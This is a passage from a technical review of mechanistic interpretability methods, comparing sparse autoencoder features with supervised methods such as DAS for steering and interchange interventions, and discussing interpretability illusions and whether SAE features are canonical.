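Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the model's input, from output features, which have an effect on its output that people can understand. A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes only what the feature responds to.

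To tell the two apart, Arad and colleagues first use the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden vector into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction most directly promotes. Of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature, the share on this list is the *input score*.

The *output score* needs an intervention. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then take the listed token that the model now ranks highest, and compute

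$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where *r* is the token's rank, |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and *p* is the token's probability. The output score is the increase in *P* over the unmodified model. It takes about one run of the model per feature and no data about the concept.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on forms of the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. Steering with it has no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

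Across 6,800 features in the two Gemma models, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. The few features with both often promoted words that accompany the expected word. For example, steering with a "contact" feature produced "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B and dropped features with low output scores:

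| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE features, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench scores. However, its rerun already scored much higher than the original before anything was removed, which the paper attributes to different instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with that rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 but only 1.2 at layer 31, so most of the gain at layer 31 did not come from selection. If the rerun was more lenient, ReFT-r1 would have benefited from it too, but nobody reran ReFT-r1.

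Arad and colleagues also report that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. That percentage is relative to LoRA's score; relative to ReFT-r1's, it is 87%. A bigger problem is that the filter removes concepts along with their features. The SAE score of 0.546 covers only concepts whose features passed the filter, while the ReFT-r1 score covers all 500. Selection shows which SAE features can steer, but it does not help a user who needs one of the discarded concepts.

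Later work supports the distinction but not this particular score. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* reports a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between how interpretable SAE features are and how well they steer. It also tests selecting features by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token probabilities. This improved steering by 53% compared with selecting by the output score, and among the features selected this way, interpretability no longer correlated with steering performance.

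Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, by checking which features fire often in posts with a given tag. On several of the eleven sites, steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though prompting was still better. One step of their selection used an output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference.

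But the tags are easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags with at least 50 posts, such as "baseball", and prompting also scored higher on them than on the original descriptions. LoRA's score comes from the original concepts, so the near-tie with LoRA doesn't compare the methods on the same concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's most convincing result is that SAE features and prompting were now almost equal at getting the concept into the text. The remaining gap was mostly in fluency and following instructions, which fits their description of steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

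### Why association is a poor guide to effect

Researchers usually find features by looking for latents whose activations rise and fall with a behaviour, and then intervene on those latents. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that, in general, such associations cannot determine the effect of the intervention.

In one of their examples, two coordinates always hold the same value *X*, and the output equals the second coordinate. Changing the first coordinate alone has no effect on the output, yet a regression on it predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising it by one will raise the output by one. More text would not reveal the mistake, because the two coordinates never differ in normal operation.

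Researchers with access to a model's weights can use a gradient to estimate a latent's causal effect. Guo and colleagues averaged the kind of gradient estimate used to rank units for circuits over prompts, and tested it on SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1, with tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. For latents selected by an association test, the gradient estimate was typically 3% to 5% as large as the effect implied by a linear probe. Small steering experiments on latents with large probe coefficients agreed with the gradient almost exactly.

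The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change from switching off a single latent in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe's figures are worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, and many of the latents fire only at earlier ones.

The difference also affects which latents one would choose. In 28 groups of similar prompts, Guo and colleagues tested how often each method identified the candidate latent with the largest steering effect when pushed by its maximum observed activation. The gradient was right 16 times, the association test 3 times and the probe once. At five times that strength, though, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most latents. The effects of strong steering can therefore be a poor guide to what a feature does at its usual values.

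Steering a concept may also require more than one latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents with the highest association scores does not give the best steering. Latents whose directions are similar to the direction of a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that the SAE has split one concept across several latents and that a good selection should include all of them.

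### Features without a fixed effect

Even a feature with a strong effect may not have the same effect in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed one feature at a time in many contexts and compared how the scores of all output tokens changed. If a feature is a good steering direction, these changes should all point roughly the same way. In three kinds of SAE for the middle of Gemma-2-2B, few features produced such consistent changes.

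They distinguish *value-like* features, which carry fixed information such as a fact about Paris, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their tasks, a random sequence of words appears twice, and the model must predict each next word in the second appearance by copying it from the first. A feature that helps with this copying doesn't promote a particular word, since the right word changes with every prompt.

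The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered, as one would expect. The effects of value-like features more often had some structure but usually spanned several directions. The comparison is imperfect because Hoang and colleagues selected the two groups differently. They found pointer-like features by their activations, which gave between 4 and 78 per task. They found value-like features with a learned mask for a city's country, which selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary. A mask that large probably includes many latents with no special connection to countries.

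Steering is the wrong test for a feature that acts as a pointer, such as one that encodes the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Strengthening "third option" should produce a letter that varies from prompt to prompt, so a judge looking for one concept in the text would find nothing consistent. An interchange intervention, as in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, can test such a feature because the hypothesised algorithm gives the correct letter for each pair of inputs.

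### Steering one concept and leaving the others alone

AxBench checks whether steered text stays fluent and relevant, but not whether steering one concept changes others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on artificial sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment and subject domain, such as science or news. They could control how often two concepts occurred together, for example by making most science sentences positive. They trained several types of SAE on hidden vectors from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

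By association, the features looked good. Most were sensitive to only one concept, though each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then took the feature most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure what changed. Their selectivity score for a feature is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the target}|}{\sum |\text{changes in values of the other concepts}|}$$

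A perfectly selective feature would have an infinite score, and a score of 1 means that the target changed as much as everything else combined. These are the averages for low (0.1) and high (0.9) correlation between two concepts in the SAE's training data:

| SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
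| Trained on differences between pairs | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering increased the target concept but also changed unrelated concepts. Correlation in the training data doesn't seem to be the main cause of these side effects, because they were already present at a correlation of 0.1 and did not consistently grow at 0.9.

The scores are not as bad as they look, because the denominator sums many changes. The other three concepts have seven to nine possible values in total. If the sum includes all of them, a selectivity of 0.3 means the target still moved two or three times as much as the average unrelated value.

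Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with an *R*² between 0.98 and 1.00, so the side effects come from each feature by itself and not from interference between features. Because the effects add up, steering several features together in the right proportions might cancel the side effects. That would amount to using labels to build a new direction from the dictionary, which is close to what supervised methods already do.

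The selectivity results cover only SAEs, so they don't show that supervised directions have fewer side effects. The classifiers also measure the model's internal state rather than its text, and steering at five times the maximum activation may move that state well outside the range the classifiers were trained on.

### What carries over to interchange interventions

Supervised directions beat SAE features in both kinds of test. DAS did better at swapping variables, and ReFT-r1 did better at producing concepts with a single direction. Both methods were trained using the effects of their own interventions. The size of the steering gap doesn't generalize, because it depends heavily on the labels, the judges and which concepts are kept in the comparison. We also can't tell from AxBench's result how SAE features compare with neurons.

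SAEs did worse at steering when features were chosen by association rather than by their effect on the output. The same problem probably hurt SAEs in Huang and colleagues' RAVEL experiments. But it can't explain the SAE results in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which already uses masks to select features by their effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues recommend.

Good steering is weak evidence that a feature holds a causal variable. The output score is highest in the last layers, where a direction can promote certain words almost directly. The "hair" feature might only raise the probability of the word "hair" and its variants. It would then steer very well even if other parts of the model determined the topic of the text.

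## Whether a high score for a supervised method shows what the model does

DAS has the highest score in nearly every comparison based on interchange interventions. This lead is evidence against SAE features only if DAS finds directions that the model uses, which a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't guarantee. A high IIA means that exchanging part of a hidden vector usually changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, but the change may occur through a pathway that is inactive when the model processes ordinary text.

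### A swap that works through unused units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. (Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, joined them as an author for the conference version.) A network turns a number *x* into three hidden units and then into an output:

$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

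The network copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *causally disconnected*. The second unit is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 on every input but would change the output if it took another value.

Let the base input be 1 and the counterfactual 5, so a successful swap should make the output 5.

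| Swap | Resulting hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The swap in the last row succeeds without changing the third unit. The two hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (2, 2, 0). Adding that to the base sets the second unit to 2, a value it doesn't take on any input. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

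This works for every pair of inputs. A swap from *x*′ into *x* gives the hidden units ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*), and the output is (*x*′ − *x*) + *x* = *x*′. The direction therefore has an IIA of 100%, although neither of the units it combines contributes to the network's normal operation. The DAS training loss is equally low for this direction and for the third unit, so training does not favor the correct one.

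A direction passes the test only if activations along it differ between the two inputs and can affect the output. In this example, the disconnected unit provides the difference and the dormant unit provides the effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that the effect is strongest when the direction combines the two units equally.

### The same effect in GPT-2

To test whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the first or the second name is repeated, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 activations reach the rest of the model through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of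 the activation space are causally disconnected.

They trained DAS to find one direction for the position signal in these activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then split each direction into a part that later components can read and a part that they can't. For the MLP, this split is exact. In the residual stream, every direction can be read by at least one later component, so they counted as readable only what the three main name-copying heads can read.

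"Preference removed" is the average percentage by which a swap reduces the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means that, on average, the model's preference has switched to the wrong name. "Flipped" is the percentage of swaps after which the model predicts the other name, as the hypothesis requires.

| What is swapped | MLP: preference removed (%) | MLP: flipped (%) | Residual stream: preference removed (%) | Residual stream: flipped (%) |
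|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8 | 0.0 | 124 | 54.8 |
| The DAS direction | 47 | 4.2 | 141 | 74.8 |
| Its readable part only | 14 | 0.2 | 128 | 63.1 |
| Its unreadable part only | 0 | 0.0 | 14 | 0.4 |

In the MLP, swapping all the activations slightly strengthens the preference, yet swapping along a single direction removes almost half of it. Most of this effect disappears when the unreadable part of the direction is removed, as in the small network. In the residual stream, the readable part alone produces nearly all of the effect. The direction that DAS found there also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the copying heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So the model uses the direction that DAS found in the residual stream, but probably doesn't use the one it found in the MLP.

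Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and added to the real model's activations only the change caused by the swap. DAS then found a direction with an even larger effect. This is their best evidence, because a layer with random weights has learned nothing about names. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, which would make them very common.

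Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect for facts in GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction can make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappears without the direction's disconnected part. This may also explain a result about ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's weights. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that, in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, which also depends on the disconnected part. Being able to edit a fact in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores it there.

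### The reply from the inventors of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist and will be common in MLPs, but deny that they are illusions.

Their best objection is that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which anyone using IIA would have called a failure. In their own work on Alpaca, DAS had reached about 85%. When they repeated the indirect object experiment, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, which agrees closely with the table. So on this task, IIA would have led a researcher to the right location.

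Wu and colleagues also point out that the share of preference removed can be misleading. If a swap lowers the probability a model gives the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half of the preference without changing anything important. The effect in GPT-2 was much larger. The model's average preference corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1, and removing 47% of it leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Several heads contribute to the position signal, so one component could matter a lot even if swapping it flips few answers.

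The reply is also right about the experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so the direction could fit a trivial algorithm, "return the counterfactual's answer". Nothing suggests it would work for other facts.

Another objection is that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the small network, the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a readable part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and an unreadable part (0, −0.4, 0.8). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping with the readable part alone raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify the third unit as an illusion.

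But this calculation uses the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues swap along its direction, which means rescaling it to length one. The swap then produces (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so the third unit passes. A footnote in the reply incorrectly claims that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its readable part points the same way. The network has only one readable direction because it has only one output number, so the example can't show whether the test works in a larger model.

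The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a real part of a model's computation. Rotating the small network's hidden units gives an equivalent network in which (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the signal and the other two directions are disconnected and dormant. Makelov and colleagues concede that these labels are therefore artificial in this example. Wu and colleagues go further and consider such directions discoveries about how the network represents things. In GPT-2, however, the same rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, as if they were one component. The random-weights result also counts against Wu and colleagues' view, because training can't have created a direction that works equally well in a random MLP.

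This debate is fairly reassuring for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Most of its swaps are in the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through, and Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS there. But they say only that the residual stream is "less prone to illusions", and they tested this on one task whose mechanism was already known.

### Any algorithm fits if the featurizer is flexible enough

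DAS can only rotate the hidden vector. This is a strong assumption about how models store variables, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without it. They allow any invertible function, which they call an alignment map, to rewrite the hidden vectors at each layer. They then prove that every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network, under five assumptions:

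- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs always have different hidden vectors, at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some hidden vector that produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, which is how researchers use interchange interventions in practice.

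A simplified version of the carry example shows why this is possible. Every sum has its own hidden vector, so we can define a map that rewrites the vector for 17 + 25 as two labels, "carry 1" and "the sum is 17 + 25". Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47 gives "carry 0" and "the sum is 17 + 25". No real input has this combination of labels, so we can assign it a hidden vector that makes the model output 32, which exists by the third assumption. The swap now gives the predicted answer, but only because we did the arithmetic when we defined the map. If both sums have the same carry, the swap returns the original vector, and the output is right only if the model could already add, so this case requires the fifth assumption.

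The second and third assumptions are the most questionable. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs. A more important limitation is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

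### Perfect scores on untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn non-linear maps, using a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. They first used the task from the original DAS experiments, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With a rotation, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer of their small network, which suggests that this layer no longer represents the variables linearly. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

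The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggest that the reversible network was too small, so in practice even a flexible map can't fit every algorithm.

For language models, they used the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the repeated name is the first or second one mentioned. They intervened at the middle layer. The two smallest models never learn the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with them too. The maps also reached 100% IIA on models of all sizes with random weights. The small models were harder to align after training than before it, possibly because their hidden vectors had become too similar.

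The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA from the start, before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. This is encouraging for ordinary DAS, though the rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that a rotation too can help solve the task.

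The non-linear map's perfect scores depended on using the same names for training and testing. When Sutter and colleagues tested it on different names, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than a general way to change the order. The experiment shows that a non-linear map can score perfectly on a model that has not learned the task, and that a fairly simple change to the test can expose this.

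Geiger and colleagues had already tried linear DAS on random networks in their original paper. For the task with two pairs of objects, which needs 16 input numbers, DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They conclude that DAS can't construct new behaviours from random structure, but their result for large networks shows that DAS can find a rotation that exploits such structure when there is enough of it. Language models have very large hidden vectors, though their inputs are also much richer.

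### Non-linear featurizers on a leaderboard

Suppose a new featurizer raises IIA by ten points on a benchmark. A rotation could only achieve this by finding better directions, but a non-linear featurizer could also do it by taking over part of the computation. The score alone isn't enough to tell which happened, so a leaderboard that ranks featurizers only by score would place the new one higher in either case.

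The shared task's non-linear submission is less worrying than this suggests, because the variant without the extra network scored about as high. The benchmark also has some protection, since Arad and colleagues describe hidden test sets for most tasks. The hidden set for indirect objects contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which makes it similar to the split on which Sutter and colleagues' map failed. But the team behind the submission entered no results for indirect objects, and the organisers list only one test set for city facts, where the team gained most.

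Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for how flexible a featurizer may be, but they suggest using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the variable is stored linearly. The carry in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is a hard case. Its low scores may mean that models store it non-linearly, but a higher score from a non-linear featurizer would be weak evidence of that. Researchers had the same problem with probes, classifiers trained to read a variable from a hidden vector, because a powerful probe may compute the variable itself. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on a solution.

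### Which checks catch which errors

Testing on new inputs detects memorisation. It did so for the non-linear map when the names changed, and it would also detect a direction fitted to one pair of facts. But it doesn't detect dormant routes, because these can generalise to new inputs. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and even a new template, and it still had its effect.

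Limiting the number of dimensions leaves fewer parameters to fit, and Sutter and colleagues found that IIA rose with the number of coordinates a non-linear map could swap. But the illusion in GPT-2 needed only one direction, so a limit doesn't rule it out. A limit can also cause the method to miss a real variable. When Makelov and colleagues allowed 100 directions instead of one, the share of flipped answers rose from 75% to 89% in the residual stream and from 4% to 13% in the MLP. Wu and colleagues' Boundless DAS avoids an arbitrary limit, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the directions it finds.

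A more direct check is to apply the method to a random network. If it scores as well there as on the trained network, its score is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. This control is hard to use with *MIB*, which drops every example that the model gets wrong, because a random language model would have almost no examples left. One could instead randomise a single component, as Makelov and colleagues did, or test the random model on the examples that the trained model gets right.

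A low score is also useful, because it shows that DAS can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to find the carry in four-digit additions with Boundless DAS, at two stages of a model's training. An intervention succeeded only if the model produced the exact predicted answer, which differed from the original in a single digit. The success rates were 1.6% and 12.5% on held-out problems. They were similar on the problems used to choose the interventions, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so memorisation doesn't explain the low scores. DAS found very little even though it could adjust a full rotation.

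Researchers can also test rival algorithms. A score of 85% for one algorithm is much stronger evidence if a plausible alternative scores 60% than if the alternative also scores 85%. In the Alpaca experiments, this comparison separated algorithms that compare a price with its limits from algorithms that use the midpoint of the range. However, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. Two algorithms with high scores may also be compatible, because one may be a less detailed version of the other. For example, one algorithm may compare both pairs of objects as separate steps, while the less detailed version does this only for the left pair.

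### What an intervention entitles one to claim

Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from IIA than these checks allow. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) says that a high IIA means "the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". Wu and colleagues are more careful in their reply, where they say that an algorithm with 100% IIA faithfully explains the network's behaviour "under the set of interventions we perform".

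Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the difference using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether a hidden vector predicts that a model will refuse a request. The second covers interventions, such as whether changing the vector changes how often the model refuses. The third covers counterfactual claims about a particular case, such as whether a given prompt would have led to a refusal if the vector had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

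Interchange interventions provide evidence on the second rung, even though researchers call the second input "counterfactual". For refusal, Joshi and colleagues say that a successful intervention supports the claim that intervening at that place changes refusals under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new attempts to get around the model's refusals. With an open model, researchers can easily rerun one prompt with one swap, but it is hard to predict the results of swaps that nobody has run.

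Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a group of hypotheses that predict the same results for all the interventions performed so far. Their example is a pair of iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so an observer needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, the third unit and the illusory direction in the small network both pass every interchange intervention. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether the second unit ever becomes active on a real input.

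This is a good argument for testing a direction on behaviours that played no part in its training. If a subspace encodes a city's country, swapping it should also change the currency the model names, even if no training prompt mentioned money. This would be a demanding test, because Makelov and colleagues cite work showing that editing one fact often fails to change the facts that logically depend on it. They made similar checks for their residual-stream direction, examining which components write to it and how it behaves on ordinary web text. Such checks take much more work than computing a score and are easier when researchers already know a lot about the mechanism.

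### Is the comparison with SAEs fair?

*MIB* trains DAS to produce the outputs that IIA then counts as correct, and DAS can learn whatever directions best produce them. An SAE's training includes no information about which variables the benchmark will test. DAS's higher score is therefore expected, and a small lead would be little reason to reject SAEs.

A latent for a dormant direction doesn't help an SAE reconstruct ordinary hidden vectors, because they don't vary along that direction. If DAS gets part of its score from such directions, even a perfect dictionary of the features the model uses would score lower than DAS. DAS's lead can therefore overstate what the dictionary is missing. Reconstruction error and the difficulty of training masks over SAE features probably widen that lead further.

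A fairer reference would use labels without training on the model's output, like the averaged features that Makelov, Lange and Nanda built for their later work on SAEs. Those features controlled GPT-2 well on the indirect object task, so SAEs that failed there were missing something that could be found without access to the score. In AxBench's steering experiments, similar averages did only slightly better than SAE features. Steering is a different test, but this suggests that most of a supervised method's lead can come from training on the output rather than from having labels.

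The comparison between SAE features and neurons doesn't have this flaw. Neither set of features was built for the benchmark, and the same kind of mask selects from both. Either set could still work through a dormant route, as any swap of part of a vector can, but training can't create a new direction that exploits one. The failure of SAE features to beat neurons is therefore harder to dismiss than their gap to DAS, even though the gap to DAS is larger.

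## What the results imply for the view that models compute with features

Someone who says that language models compute with features may mean any of three things:

- Models represent variables as directions in their hidden vectors.
- There is one natural set of such directions, which depends on the model and not on who is studying it.
- SAEs find that set.

Each claim depends on the one before it. But a model could use directions without having a fixed list of them, and SAEs could fail to find a fixed list even if one exists. Arguments about SAEs often treat these claims as one, for example when people take a low SAE score as evidence against features in general.

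### What the swaps can settle

The success of DAS fits the claim that models represent variables as directions, but it is better evidence that a variable occupies a subspace than that it has a direction of its own. DAS finds subspaces, and many of the successful ones had far more than one dimension. For example, 16 directions were enough to change the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question while mostly leaving the letters alone. Dormant directions may account for some of the score, but probably not most of it in the residual stream.

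DAS can't show whether there is one natural set of features, because the experimenter chooses which variable to look for. Suppose the model in the earlier two-neuron example, which stores *X* along (1, 1)/√2 and *Y* along (1, −1)/√2, outputs *X* + *Y*. Swapping along either direction gives the output predicted for changing that variable alone. But the first neuron equals (*X* + *Y*)/√2, so swapping it gives the output predicted for changing the sum. All three directions therefore get a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), even though the space has only two dimensions. If earlier layers write *X* and *Y* separately and later layers read only the sum, one could reasonably call any of the three a feature.

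Low SAE scores are evidence against the claim that SAEs find the natural set of features, subject to the reservations about masks and reconstruction error. They aren't evidence for or against the existence of such a set, because an SAE would score badly both if it missed the natural features and if there were none to find.

### Are SAE latents complete and atomic?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested more directly for a natural set of units. They call a set *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

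Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2 small, latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 mostly improved the reconstruction.

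By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 21% higher than the larger one's on inputs where this latent was off, and 31% higher where it was on, so the smaller SAE had missed something. This is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but it's also consistent with a complete set of features existing and small SAEs containing only part of it.

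The atomicity test is a bigger problem for SAEs. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

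I don't think this shows that the Einstein latent is just the sum of its parts. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so almost half of a typical latent is unexplained. Some of the unexplained part of the Einstein latent could be specific to Einstein. A model might also represent Einstein as a unit, with a direction close to those of other scientists because similar text follows mentions of him and of them.

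But merged latents are to be expected, because the sparsity penalty favours them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active for every coloured shape. A larger SAE can instead learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine for the same reason that it favoured the "both" latent in the two-variable example. A larger dictionary can therefore be less atomic. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

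### Same data, different features

The simplest test of uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

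SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained with different seeds on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B and SAEs with about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Adding more seeds increased the share of matched latents slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents had accurate descriptions, so a researcher who trains one SAE will miss interpretable features that another run would have found.

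Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the model's activations, not a universal list of what the model uses. If two dictionaries differ, at most one can be exactly the natural set of features. But the result doesn't rule out that both contain part of that set, and the latents they share are the obvious candidates.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* with 96 SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if at most 5% do. About 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell between the two thresholds.

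Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off stable latents with switching off four times as many unstable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Switching off the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. An SAE user who cares about the bulk of the model's behaviour therefore has less reason to worry about the choice of seed than the 30% figure suggests.

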